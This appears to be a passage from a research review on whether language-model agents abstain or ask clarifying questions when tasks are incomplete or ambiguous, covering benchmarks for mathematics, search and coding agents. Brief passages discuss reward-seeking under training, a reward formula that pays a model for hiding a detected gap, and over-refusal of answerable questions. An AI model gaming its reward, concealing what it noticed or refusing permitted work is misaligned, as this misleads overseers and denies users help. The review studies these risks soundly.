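Larger shares did more harm. With half the problems unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.36 to 0.25, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct held steady. The reward rule gives one reason to expect this. Let q be the share of unanswerable problems, and suppose the model can't tell them apart from the rest. Abstaining on everything earns q, and answering everything earns (1 − q)p. Abstaining is better when

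p < q/(1 − q).

At q = 0.1 this holds only if the model solves fewer than 11% of the solvable problems, but at q = 0.5 it holds for any model that doesn't solve them all. An unsure model then does best to say "I don't know", even to problems it could have solved, which is the mathematical counterpart of over-asking. The 50% mixture also contained half as many solvable problems, and the accuracy figures don't show how much of the loss came from each cause.

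The jump on factual questions is the most surprising result in the table, because all the training problems were mathematical. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but the evidence for that is incomplete. Every factual question in the test was unanswerable, and all five tests with solvable questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would have done just as well. The models clearly carried abstaining over to another subject, but they may not have learned to tell when it was appropriate there.

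### Abstention at each stage of training

Shi and colleagues studied one method on small models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others are underspecified, such as one that asks for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. For three of the datasets, the researchers took existing mathematics and science questions and deleted everything before the final sentence.

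*AbstentionBench* counts a response as abstention if it says "I don't know", names what is missing, gives an answer with suitable caveats, or asks for clarification. This broad definition makes the benchmark more relevant to agents, although its scores don't separate clarifying questions from other forms of abstention. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

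To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B abstained on 46% of the questions where it should have, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B. s1.1 32B abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The average drop was 24 percentage points. Both reasoning models were more accurate than the originals on answerable questions, by three and five points. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most.

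Letting s1.1 reason for longer didn't make it abstain more often. As its limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), its accuracy improved, but its abstention rate stayed the same on one set of word problems and fell on another. But OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the questions, about as often as good ordinary models, and had nearly the highest accuracy of all. OpenAI hasn't released a version of o1 without the reasoning training, so nobody outside the company can make the same before-and-after comparison.

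Both models that declined learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitated worked solutions from another model and no grader scored their attempts. The rule that a guess earns at least as much as abstaining therefore never applied to them directly. They could still have picked up its effects, because R1, the model that DeepSeek R1 Distill imitates, was trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The examples alone may also have been enough to cause the decline, since a model that sees only problems worked through to an answer has no examples of stopping without one.

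*AbstentionBench* also tracks one model through its training. Tülu 3 is a family of models built from Llama 3.1, and its developers released a copy after each training stage. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of responses labelled by which is better, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. The table gives averages over all the datasets.

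| Stage | 8B: abstention | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstention | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Reinforcement learning reduced abstention by only two points in the smaller model and one in the larger, though Kirichenko and colleagues stress the reduction. This is far smaller than the collapse that Shi and colleagues saw. The two experiments differ in their prompts, scoring and training recipes, any of which could explain the contrast. Preference training had already raised abstention by ten points in both sizes, so the finished models abstained more than the base models did.

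The averages obscure the results for the category closest to an incomplete request, questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. On these, Tülu's training made abstention worse than in the base model, and the sharpest drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before any grader was involved. The larger models showed a similar pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few underspecified prompts. If they are right, the argument about fully specified tasks applies to imitation as well as to reward. But they are guessing from the make-up of the datasets, and nobody has retrained Tülu with more incomplete prompts to check. Some of Tülu's gains in other categories may also be inflated, because its training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the collections in the benchmark.

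### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Training could reduce abstention by making a model worse at spotting gaps, or by changing what it does after spotting one. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of the second. Their reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working, then gave a definite answer. A system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) describing when not to answer also raised abstention, without causing many more refusals of answerable questions.

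In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. Half of the 1,000 test questions came from AbstentionBench and half from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to stop and abstain if it was.

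Even with that warning, the reasoning versions did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The instruction-tuned versions as a group did better on the unanswerable ones, although four of the six families account for this result. The statistical comparison concerns the gap between the two scores, which reasoning training would widen just by improving scores on answerable questions. The comparison is therefore less direct evidence of a loss than the before-and-after figures in *AbstentionBench*.

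The researchers also gave 24 of these questions to people and analysed responses from 83 participants, each of whom chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before writing anything else. Every reasoning model abstained less reliably than the participants. People had the easier task, since they had seen an example of each kind of question and had to press one of two buttons. The more telling difference is that people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more when there was no answer.

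A language model labelled each sentence of the reasoning by whether it said that information was missing, to show what the extra working contained. On unanswerable questions, the first such sentence appeared within roughly the first quarter of the reasoning. The models then kept going, and in some cases they estimated the missing number, for instance by assuming a typical number of students on a campus, and calculated from there.

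So these models could often detect that information was missing, at least when it was a number in a school problem. This fits how quickly the larger models in the hallucination experiment learned to abstain, and it suggests that similar training could restore the behaviour without teaching a new skill. Missing information is harder to detect in office work. The request to remove inactive customers, for example, looks complete until somebody thinks of a second meaning.

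Tsvilodub and colleagues tried such training on four small reasoning models, with a reward meant to stop the reasoning once it had found a gap. Let n be the number of sentences in the reasoning and k the position of the first one to say that something is missing. The reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

A correct outcome is either a right answer or a justified abstention. A model that notices the gap at sentence 10 but abstains only at sentence 40 earns 0.625, while one that notices it at the same point and stops at sentence 12 earns about 0.92. If the model never mentions a gap in its reasoning, the last term is zero.

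Under this formula, a model that is going to guess anyway earns more if it doesn't mention the gap it has noticed. A model that mentions the gap at sentence 10 of 40 and then guesses earns 0.125, while one that guesses without ever mentioning it earns 0.5. Abstaining correctly always earns more than 0.5, so the best policy is still the intended one. Training doesn't seem to have taught the models to keep quiet about gaps. In three of the four models, the first mention of missing information stayed in about the same place after training, and in the fourth it came earlier.

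This reward raised abstention by an average of 14.7% and shortened the reasoning by 44%, but it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about three points. Most of the improvement in abstention probably came from the training questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable, and not from the new formula. On a test of school mathematics problems, a plain reward that gave credit only for a correct outcome produced at least as much abstention as the new one in three of the four models. The new formula's clearer benefits were shorter reasoning and better accuracy on the *AbstentionBench* questions that had answers.

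On a separate set of 1,000 questions, one of the models trained with the new reward abstained correctly 83% of the time, up from 79% before training, but it also declined 18% of the questions it should have answered. An assistant that refused nearly one in five answerable requests would soon annoy its users. A clarifying question would inconvenience them less than a refusal, which is another reason to train models to ask.

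### How a habit could spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a way to describe how reinforcement learning changes behaviour that the reward doesn't mention. They call any measurable property of a response a trait. Give each response a score s, here 1 if it abstains and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that response's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is then the covariance of ω and s:

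ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. It means that a trait becomes more common if the responses that have it gain probability, whatever the reason.

Suppose a model abstains in 30% of its responses to some solvable problems, answers correctly in 35% and answers wrongly in 35%. A training step makes each correct response 1.2 times as likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if all the other responses shrink in proportion, each becomes about 0.89 times as likely. Abstention falls from 30% to about 26.8%, a change of −0.032, which is the covariance. Abstentions and wrong answers shrink by the same proportion because neither is ever rewarded.

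The equation holds for any set of prompts, including ones not used in training. For those unused prompts, however, ω depends on how the model generalises, and researchers have to measure it. Soubki and colleagues measured it for a different habit, following another person's suggested answer. They trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt, and they rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. It did so even though training had never rewarded following a wrong suggestion and, when only half the suggestions were right, had included plenty of wrong ones. Acting without asking could likewise spread from tasks where it usually works to tasks where it fails, although a larger model, better able to do the arithmetic, might have learned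 to check the suggestions.

Agents train in many environments, and that variety may affect which strategies they learn. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The main example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and aims for that. *Physics of RL* makes a similar prediction from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start very rare and still come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

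Finishing the job without consulting anyone also works across environments, if the tasks are complete. Training on coding, mathematics and search would each strengthen this strategy, while only mathematics would strengthen a trick that helps only there. But a model that first checks whether anything is missing, and acts only if nothing is, would succeed on all the same tasks. Adding more kinds of complete task can't favour either policy, except that checking takes a little longer and some training penalises length. Variety would help the model learn the difference only if some environments contained incomplete tasks and somebody to ask.

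The prediction is also new, and the evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the open model Olmo 3 to repeat an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, and did not find the increase in reward-seeking that they reported. Apollo Research presents its framework as a tool for understanding misaligned traits, so applying it to clarifying questions is an extrapolation.

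## Search agents given ambiguous queries

The models in the mathematics experiments had nobody to ask. Tests of search agents, which look things up on the web over many steps, can include a simulated user, because it is easy to write down the facts that settle an ambiguous query and give them to that user. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025; revised version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2026) is one such test. It uses 210 questions, about two thirds in English and the rest in Chinese, to test whether an agent that can both search and ask will find out what the user has in mind.

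### How the questions work

To write a question, an annotator chooses an obscure target and a popular distractor that resembles it. The question describes only attributes that the two share. The annotator puts attributes that distinguish the target from the distractor into a hidden context, which only the simulated user sees.

One target is Hornussen, a Swiss team sport, and its distractor is baseball. The question describes a sport in which two teams alternate between offence and defence, players take turns striking a projectile that often exceeds 100 mph, defenders try to intercept it in the air, and players need protective gear. Most people would answer baseball. In the hidden context, the projectile is a plastic puck, the hitters whip it with a long wooden rod, and the field is fan-shaped and about 300 metres long. An agent could rule out baseball by asking whether the players hit a ball.

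The agent normally has ten rounds. In each one, it can search the web, ask the user a yes-or-no question or give its final answer. GPT-4o plays the user and replies only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", according to the hidden context. An agent that answers without asking does so despite instructions to identify all the missing information beforehand and a warning that its first understanding is probably incomplete.

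Deng and colleagues also tried to make sure that searching alone would not be enough. They looked through the first five pages of Google results for each question, and had GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt it with a search engine but no user. If at least two models succeeded, annotators rewrote the question to be more ambiguous.

### How often the agents asked

GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models, at 13.73%. When the researchers gave eight models the hidden context, GPT-5 scored 67.88% and OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 71.50%. Both models could answer most of the questions once they had the facts, but they rarely obtained those facts.

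Nine of the 17 models spent less than 12% of their rounds asking questions. GPT-5 spent 31%, or about 1.3 questions per task, while GLM-4.5 asked roughly one question per 58 tasks. GPT-4o-mini spent 74% of its rounds asking and still scored only 7%, so asking often was not enough to score well.

The table shows the eight models that Deng and colleagues tested under every condition. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns show accuracy.

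| Model | Rounds spent asking | Search only | Asking only | Search and asking | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.9 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 15.0 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.6 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 40.9 |
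| Kimi K2 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 53.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 64.8 |

Six of the eight models did clearly better when they could ask but not search than when they could do both. The simulated user was the same in both conditions, so access to the search engine seems to have made the agents less likely to ask. Coding agents may learn a similar preference from their training tasks, but this experiment doesn't show where the search agents got theirs.

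Overconfidence is another possible explanation. GPT-5's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, was 69 percentage points. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 82%, but it was right only 14% of the time. Under the decision rule from the first section, a user's answer that settles the matter is worth 1 − p, so GPT-5 would have valued one at 0.18 when it was worth 0.86. An agent that overestimates p by this much will ask too little even if it follows the rule, and a popular distractor makes such an overestimate more likely.

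Reluctance to ask was also not every model's main problem. Deng and colleagues attribute 70.5% of GPT-5's failures to answering confidently after little interaction. In 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, the agent had gathered some information but still chose the wrong candidate.

### Forcing the agent to ask

On a subset of 50 questions, the researchers varied the number of rounds. GPT-5 scored 14% with five rounds, 16% with ten and 20% with twenty, and the average number of questions it asked rose only from 1.1 to 1.9. They then required agents to ask a minimum number of questions, from two to ten, before answering. GPT-5's score reached 40% when it had to ask at least eight.

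Deng and colleagues describe this as a rise from 14% to 40%, but the 14% comes from the five-round condition. Some of the forced runs averaged more than eleven questions, which is too many for the paper's stated limit of ten rounds, so the 20% that GPT-5 scored with twenty rounds is probably a fairer baseline. Even against that baseline, the number of correct answers rose from 10 to 20 out of 50.

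The forced condition made GPT-5 ask more questions without changing the model itself. If GPT-5 had been unable to think of useful questions or use the replies, the extra questions would only have wasted rounds. Its improvement therefore suggests that it had some ability to ask that it didn't normally use. Training would produce this pattern if it suppressed the habit of asking but left the skill intact, or if it gave the model no practice in deciding when to ask.

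Agents forced to ask questions also had to work longer before answering, and the researchers did not test forcing them to search more instead. Extra searching probably would have helped less, since GPT-5 scored only 9.5% with search alone.

The gains were smaller for other models. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 10% at best to 24%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 8% to 18%. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve at all, although it asked more than eleven questions per task. The researchers found that 38% of GPT-5's questions helped, compared with 22% of GPT-4o-mini's.

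Forcing an agent to ask questions had the opposite effect on financial queries. Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *FinInteract*, used the same three actions with 173 questions about company reports, such as "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" The answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the division that runs its apps. GPT-5 scored 20.2% when it could choose whether to ask, and 1.5% when it had to ask four questions. When free to choose, it already asked at least one question on 99% of the tasks, so there was little reluctance for the requirement to correct. Wang and colleagues say the compulsory questions helped little and used up its rounds, though four questions should have left it several rounds to answer.

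Many of the failures in *FinInteract* came after the user had replied. GPT-4o asked an average of 4.7 questions per task, yet 87% of its wrong responses still gave no definite answer and instead, for example, asked for the exact period again. A model can thus ask questions regularly without being able to use the replies.

### Fifteen months of better searching

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, and its queries contain everything the agent needs to identify the answer. Over the 15 months that Deng and colleagues tracked, BrowseComp scores rose from about 10% to 70%. Models released over the same period scored between about 6% and 14% on InteractComp, with no clear upward trend. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists newer BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for Astra and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. The newest models in the InteractComp results date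 from 2025.

The way the questions were screened probably flattened the InteractComp trend. Annotators rewrote questions that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the newest models tested, could answer by searching. This would have hidden some of the newer models' progress in search, but not any progress in asking, because the screening runs had no user to ask.

Comparing scores on the same questions under different conditions is fairer. With the full context, GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 40.9%, and GPT-5 scored 67.9%. When they had to ask for the context, GPT-4o scored 7.6% and GPT-5 scored 13.7%, each about a fifth of its full-context score. Although GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at using the context, it was hardly better at obtaining it.

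These results support one part of the argument about fully specified tasks, which is that an agent can be skilled at them without being good at asking users questions. If that skill were enough, developers could train only on fully specified tasks and expect their agents to start consulting users as they became more capable.

The comparison can't show that complete tasks caused the failure, because the models come from different companies and differ in size, data and training methods. The mathematics experiments changed only the training problems. If models had asked steadily less as they trained on a greater number of complete tasks, that would have suggested that the training suppressed asking. Flat scores are just as compatible with training that never affected asking.

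### How artificial the test is

People seldom describe a sport in nearly eighty words without mentioning anything distinctive about it. For example, someone thinking of Hornussen would probably mention the puck. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) also object that some InteractComp questions depend more on what a model already knows than on searching, and that yes-or-no replies can't capture how real users describe what they want.

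One failed attempt at the Hornussen question shows how much the format can matter. The agent asked whether the projectile was a ball (no), whether it was a puck (yes), whether players hit it with sticks (yes) and whether they played on ice. The simulated user replied "I don't know" to the last question because the hidden context doesn't mention ice. After three searches for hockey-like sports, the agent answered "ice hockey" with 75% confidence. A person who knew the sport would have said it isn't played on ice, which would have ruled out that answer.

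Deng and colleagues defend the design by arguing that users' queries are most ambiguous between similar things with overlapping attributes. They say they restricted the replies to make failures easier to diagnose, though this made the replies somewhat less realistic. When they let the simulated user answer freely, GPT-5's score rose from 13.7% to 25.7% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 11.7% to 17.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed. The restricted replies therefore explain part of the low scores, but even with free answers GPT-5 scored 42 points lower than it did with full context.

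This answers the objection to yes-or-no replies better than the objection to the questions. Annotators made the questions hard on purpose, so a score of 13.73% is weak evidence of how often agents fail ordinary users. The differences between conditions are more informative because every condition used the same questions.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) also tested ten older models on ordinary queries, using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, which is based on real searches. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones 60–80% of the time, but many also called clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at telling the two apart than that figure suggests. When the models simply had to answer, even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving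 them relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less, much as a search engine seems to have done in InteractComp.

### Models from 2026

Tao and colleagues designed their test, DiscoBench, to be more realistic. Each of its 211 tasks is a chain of searches with one to three ambiguous steps, and the simulated user replies with clues in ordinary language. The standard prompt doesn't mention ambiguity. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored highest at 43.1%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 39.8%. Gemini scored 81.0% on questions without the ambiguity.

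The tasks averaged 2.2 ambiguous steps, but Doubao asked only 0.84 questions per task and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.58. (Agents that went wrong early may not have reached the later steps.) A prompt that warned of ambiguity and encouraged questions raised the average accuracy of ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions, but its accuracy did not improve. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task under the standard prompt, but about 90% of those questions got it past the ambiguous step, which again suggests that the model could ask useful questions but seldom did.

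On ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked the user succeeded 93% of the time. Those that guessed immediately succeeded 57% of the time, and those that searched repeatedly before guessing succeeded 52% of the time. The agents chose their own strategies, so the steps that prompted repeated searching may have been harder. But Tao and colleagues point out that repeated searching often means the agent has already found several candidates. Those agents had good reason to ask the user but kept searching.

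Of the seven newer models tested in *FinInteract*, only Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher when it could ask clarifying questions as well as search. In a trial with 50 tasks, its score rose from 6% to 30%, while GPT-5.6 fell from 36% to 30% (three tasks) and Claude Sonnet 5 from 46% to 44% (one task). The task is also hard for people. Two annotators with financial training, allowed one yes-or-no question per task, scored 30%.

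OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. The announcement gives examples but no measurements, although Astra asked more often than the other models on the information tasks in PersonaCUABench.

The setting can change how often a model asks even when its training stays the same. GPT-4o asked at least one question on 99% of the finance tasks, but it asked for clarification on 2.5% of AmbigQA questions when Wang and colleagues allowed it to.

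## Coding agents given incomplete instructions

If training on complete tasks teaches agents not to ask, the habit should be strongest in coding, because the open coding datasets consist largely of such tasks. Several groups have tested coding agents by taking complete tasks and removing details from the requests, so the researchers know exactly what is missing. They then compare the agents' results with and without someone to ask.

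### Shortened bug reports

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary of the general problem, leaving out details needed to solve it. Six models then worked under three conditions. In the full condition, the agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the hidden condition, it received only the summary. The agent could not ask questions in either of these conditions. In the interaction condition, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, who had the full issue, the discussion and a list of the files to change. The prompt in this condition required the agent to ask questions, because most models otherwise started work without asking.

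One summary describes an unnamed method that fails on byte input in Python 3, although a similar method handles such input. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method was failing, and the simulated user replied that it was Header.fromstring.

All six models solved more issues when they could ask than in the hidden condition, but fewer than in the full condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full performance and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These figures include issues that the models could solve without asking, so they overstate what the answers contributed. If H, I and F are the solve rates in the hidden, interaction and full conditions, the share of the lost performance that the answers recovered is

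(I − H)/(F − H).

No model's solve rate rose by more than 74% from the hidden condition to the interaction condition. For Claude Sonnet 4, this means the hidden solve rate was at least 51% of the rate with full instructions, so the answers recovered at most about 77% of the loss. For Llama, the limit is about a third. These limits are approximate because the paper gives Claude Sonnet 4's solve rate with answers as below 50% in one place and above 60% in another.

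A separate experiment tested whether the models could tell complete requests from incomplete ones. Each issue appeared either in full or as a summary, and the agent could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt told it to ask if anything was unclear, a moderate one told it to check carefully for missing details, and a strong one told it that it needed those details to succeed. Each table cell gives the share of incomplete requests on which the model asked, then the share of complete requests on which it asked.

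| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Prompts changed how often most models asked questions, but only Claude Sonnet 4 became clearly better at recognizing when to ask without also asking more about complete requests. Llama asked at about the same rate whether or not anything was missing, and DeepSeek asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well with the moderate prompt partly because half the requests in the test were incomplete. If only one in ten were incomplete, about 70% of the requests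 it asked about would be complete.

The missing information should have been easy to notice. The summaries kept an average of 18% of the words in the original issues and lacked the error messages and code that even vague bug reports often include.

Qwen 3 Coder is about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench, but it never asked the user a question. To test it in the interaction condition, the researchers had to add a step in which it could only ask questions. It then asked about six per issue, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, and obtained more information than any other model. When the user told it which files to change, it searched the code for them anyway. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe this as rigid adherence to the routine for SWE-bench tasks, which involves no user.

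The model can ask questions when forced to, so its failure to ask otherwise looks like a habit learned from coding tasks. But this evidence comes from one model, and the researchers did not vary its training or test whether it would ask more if the request looked less like a SWE-bench task.

### Checking that the missing detail matters

When a summary omits most of an issue, it is unclear which missing detail caused the failure. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed only one or two details at a time. They made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from SWE-Bench Pro; MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of online tools; and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company.

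A language model first divides each request into small pieces of information. It rates how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could work out the right one, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The priority for removal is

harm × (1 − guessability).

The name of an input file might score 1 for harm and 0.5 for guessability, since the agent could list the files in the folder. Its priority would then be 0.5. The required name of an output file, which appears nowhere else, would have a priority of 1.

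These ratings are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues ran agents on each incomplete version several times. They call a version outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed but the results vary, and benign if every run succeeds. They also discard versions that are complete but different tasks. For example, removing the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves "find all users", which is still a sensible request.

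The labels depend on chance and on which agent was run. An agent with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly would still fail three runs in a row 30% of the time. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical versions at least once in three attempts without asking. GPT-5.2 solved none of them and all 69 of the other versions, which suggests that the labels came from its own runs. If so, some of its later improvement came from retrying tasks on which it had been unlucky.

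In the main comparison, the agents were told that information might be missing and that they could use a tool to ask a simulated user. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked, followed by the change in the percentage of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Online tools (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
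| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1 |

All four models asked questions least often on coding tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did. This would be expected if coding practice suppresses questions, but the missing details were also easier to infer from code. Without asking, the models solved an average of 73% of the incomplete coding tasks, compared with 44% of the incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks.

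Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to infer missing details doesn't fully justify its failure to ask for them. On the outcome-critical versions of the coding tasks, it succeeded 45% of the time without a user, 48% with one, and 96% with the full request. It had been told that it could ask, and doing so could have improved its results a great deal.

How often models ask also depends on the set-up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models a tool for asking the user questions during incomplete office tasks taken from LHAW. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

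Pu and colleagues also measured the gain per question. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more tasks out of 100 when they could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about six questions for each additional task solved, while GPT-5.2 asked about fourteen.

An average doesn't show whether later questions help less than earlier ones, so the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user's time and measured its partial progress on the tasks. When the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs and its partial progress rose by 16.7 percentage points. With the standard instructions, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions thus added about 0.11 points each, and the next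 80 only about 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have dropped its less valuable questions first when told that the user was busy. How many questions it should ask depends on how much the user's time is worth, which the study doesn't estimate.

### Faults in the questions

A language model looked for seven kinds of failure in the runs where the agent asked questions. The agent could word questions badly, ask about the wrong thing, ask too much, ask too little, or ask at the wrong time. It could also misunderstand the reply or fail to use it. GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of these runs, and Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%. Across all the models, agents asked too little in 26% of runs with questions and in 48% of those that failed. Harder tasks could have caused both the poor questions and the failures, so better questions might not have prevented the failures.

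The checker also faulted the wording of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of these runs, mostly because the model put several questions into one message. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) counts the same behaviour as efficient. It removed information from short programming problems and measured how many turns agents took to recover it. GPT-5-Coder grouped its questions and recovered 95% of the missing technical requirements, averaging 1.5 turns for each one. Qwen2.5-Coder asked piecemeal and recovered 64%, averaging 2.4 turns. A user who has to stop other work to reply would probably prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions, so the LHAW checker seems too strict on this point.

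Vague wording may do more harm than leaving a detail out. In *ClarEval*, GPT-4o solved 89% of problems with clear instructions, about 10% when a goal or requirement was missing, and 6.7% when a vague term replaced a precise one. The last two scores differ by only five or six problems if, as the percentages suggest, the comparison used the original HumanEval test's 164 problems. LHAW gives stronger evidence. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of office tasks after the researchers deleted details and 19.2% after they replaced the details with phrases such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to notice a missing detail than to question a vague phrase.

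*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when it tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, mostly command-line work. Agents succeeded on 25.0% of runs when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing, but nobody answered their questions. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average on the complete task. This raised the estimated success rate to 31.6% with an ambiguous goal and 36.6% with a missing one. The pattern fits LHAW's suggestion that a missing goal leaves the agent with less to work from but makes it more likely to ask.

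### One agent to find gaps, another to write code

In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) changed how the work was organised without changing the model. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, an open harness for coding agents, on a version of SWE-bench Verified with incomplete instructions. With one agent exploring and editing the code and another looking for missing information, the system solved 69.40% of the tasks, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that did both jobs.

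According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the paper's June revision, the model solved 54.80% of tasks with nobody to ask and 70.40% with complete instructions. The single agent therefore recovered 41% of that difference, and the pair recovered 94%.

The pair also asked selectively, on 68.8% of the tasks, with about three questions on each. On the rest it solved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% that the model solved with nobody to ask, so not asking did no noticeable harm there. These figures imply that the model alone had solved only about 44% of the tasks where the pair did ask. The pair solved 66% of them, a gain of about seven percentage points per question. By the decision rule, those questions were worthwhile on average if the burden of each one on the user was less than 0.07 of the value of a solved task.

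With Kimi K2.6, a model with publicly available weights, the pair also solved 69.40% of tasks, but it asked questions on 87% of them and averaged 8.7 questions per task. Splitting the work improved the results, but the pair could still ask many questions.

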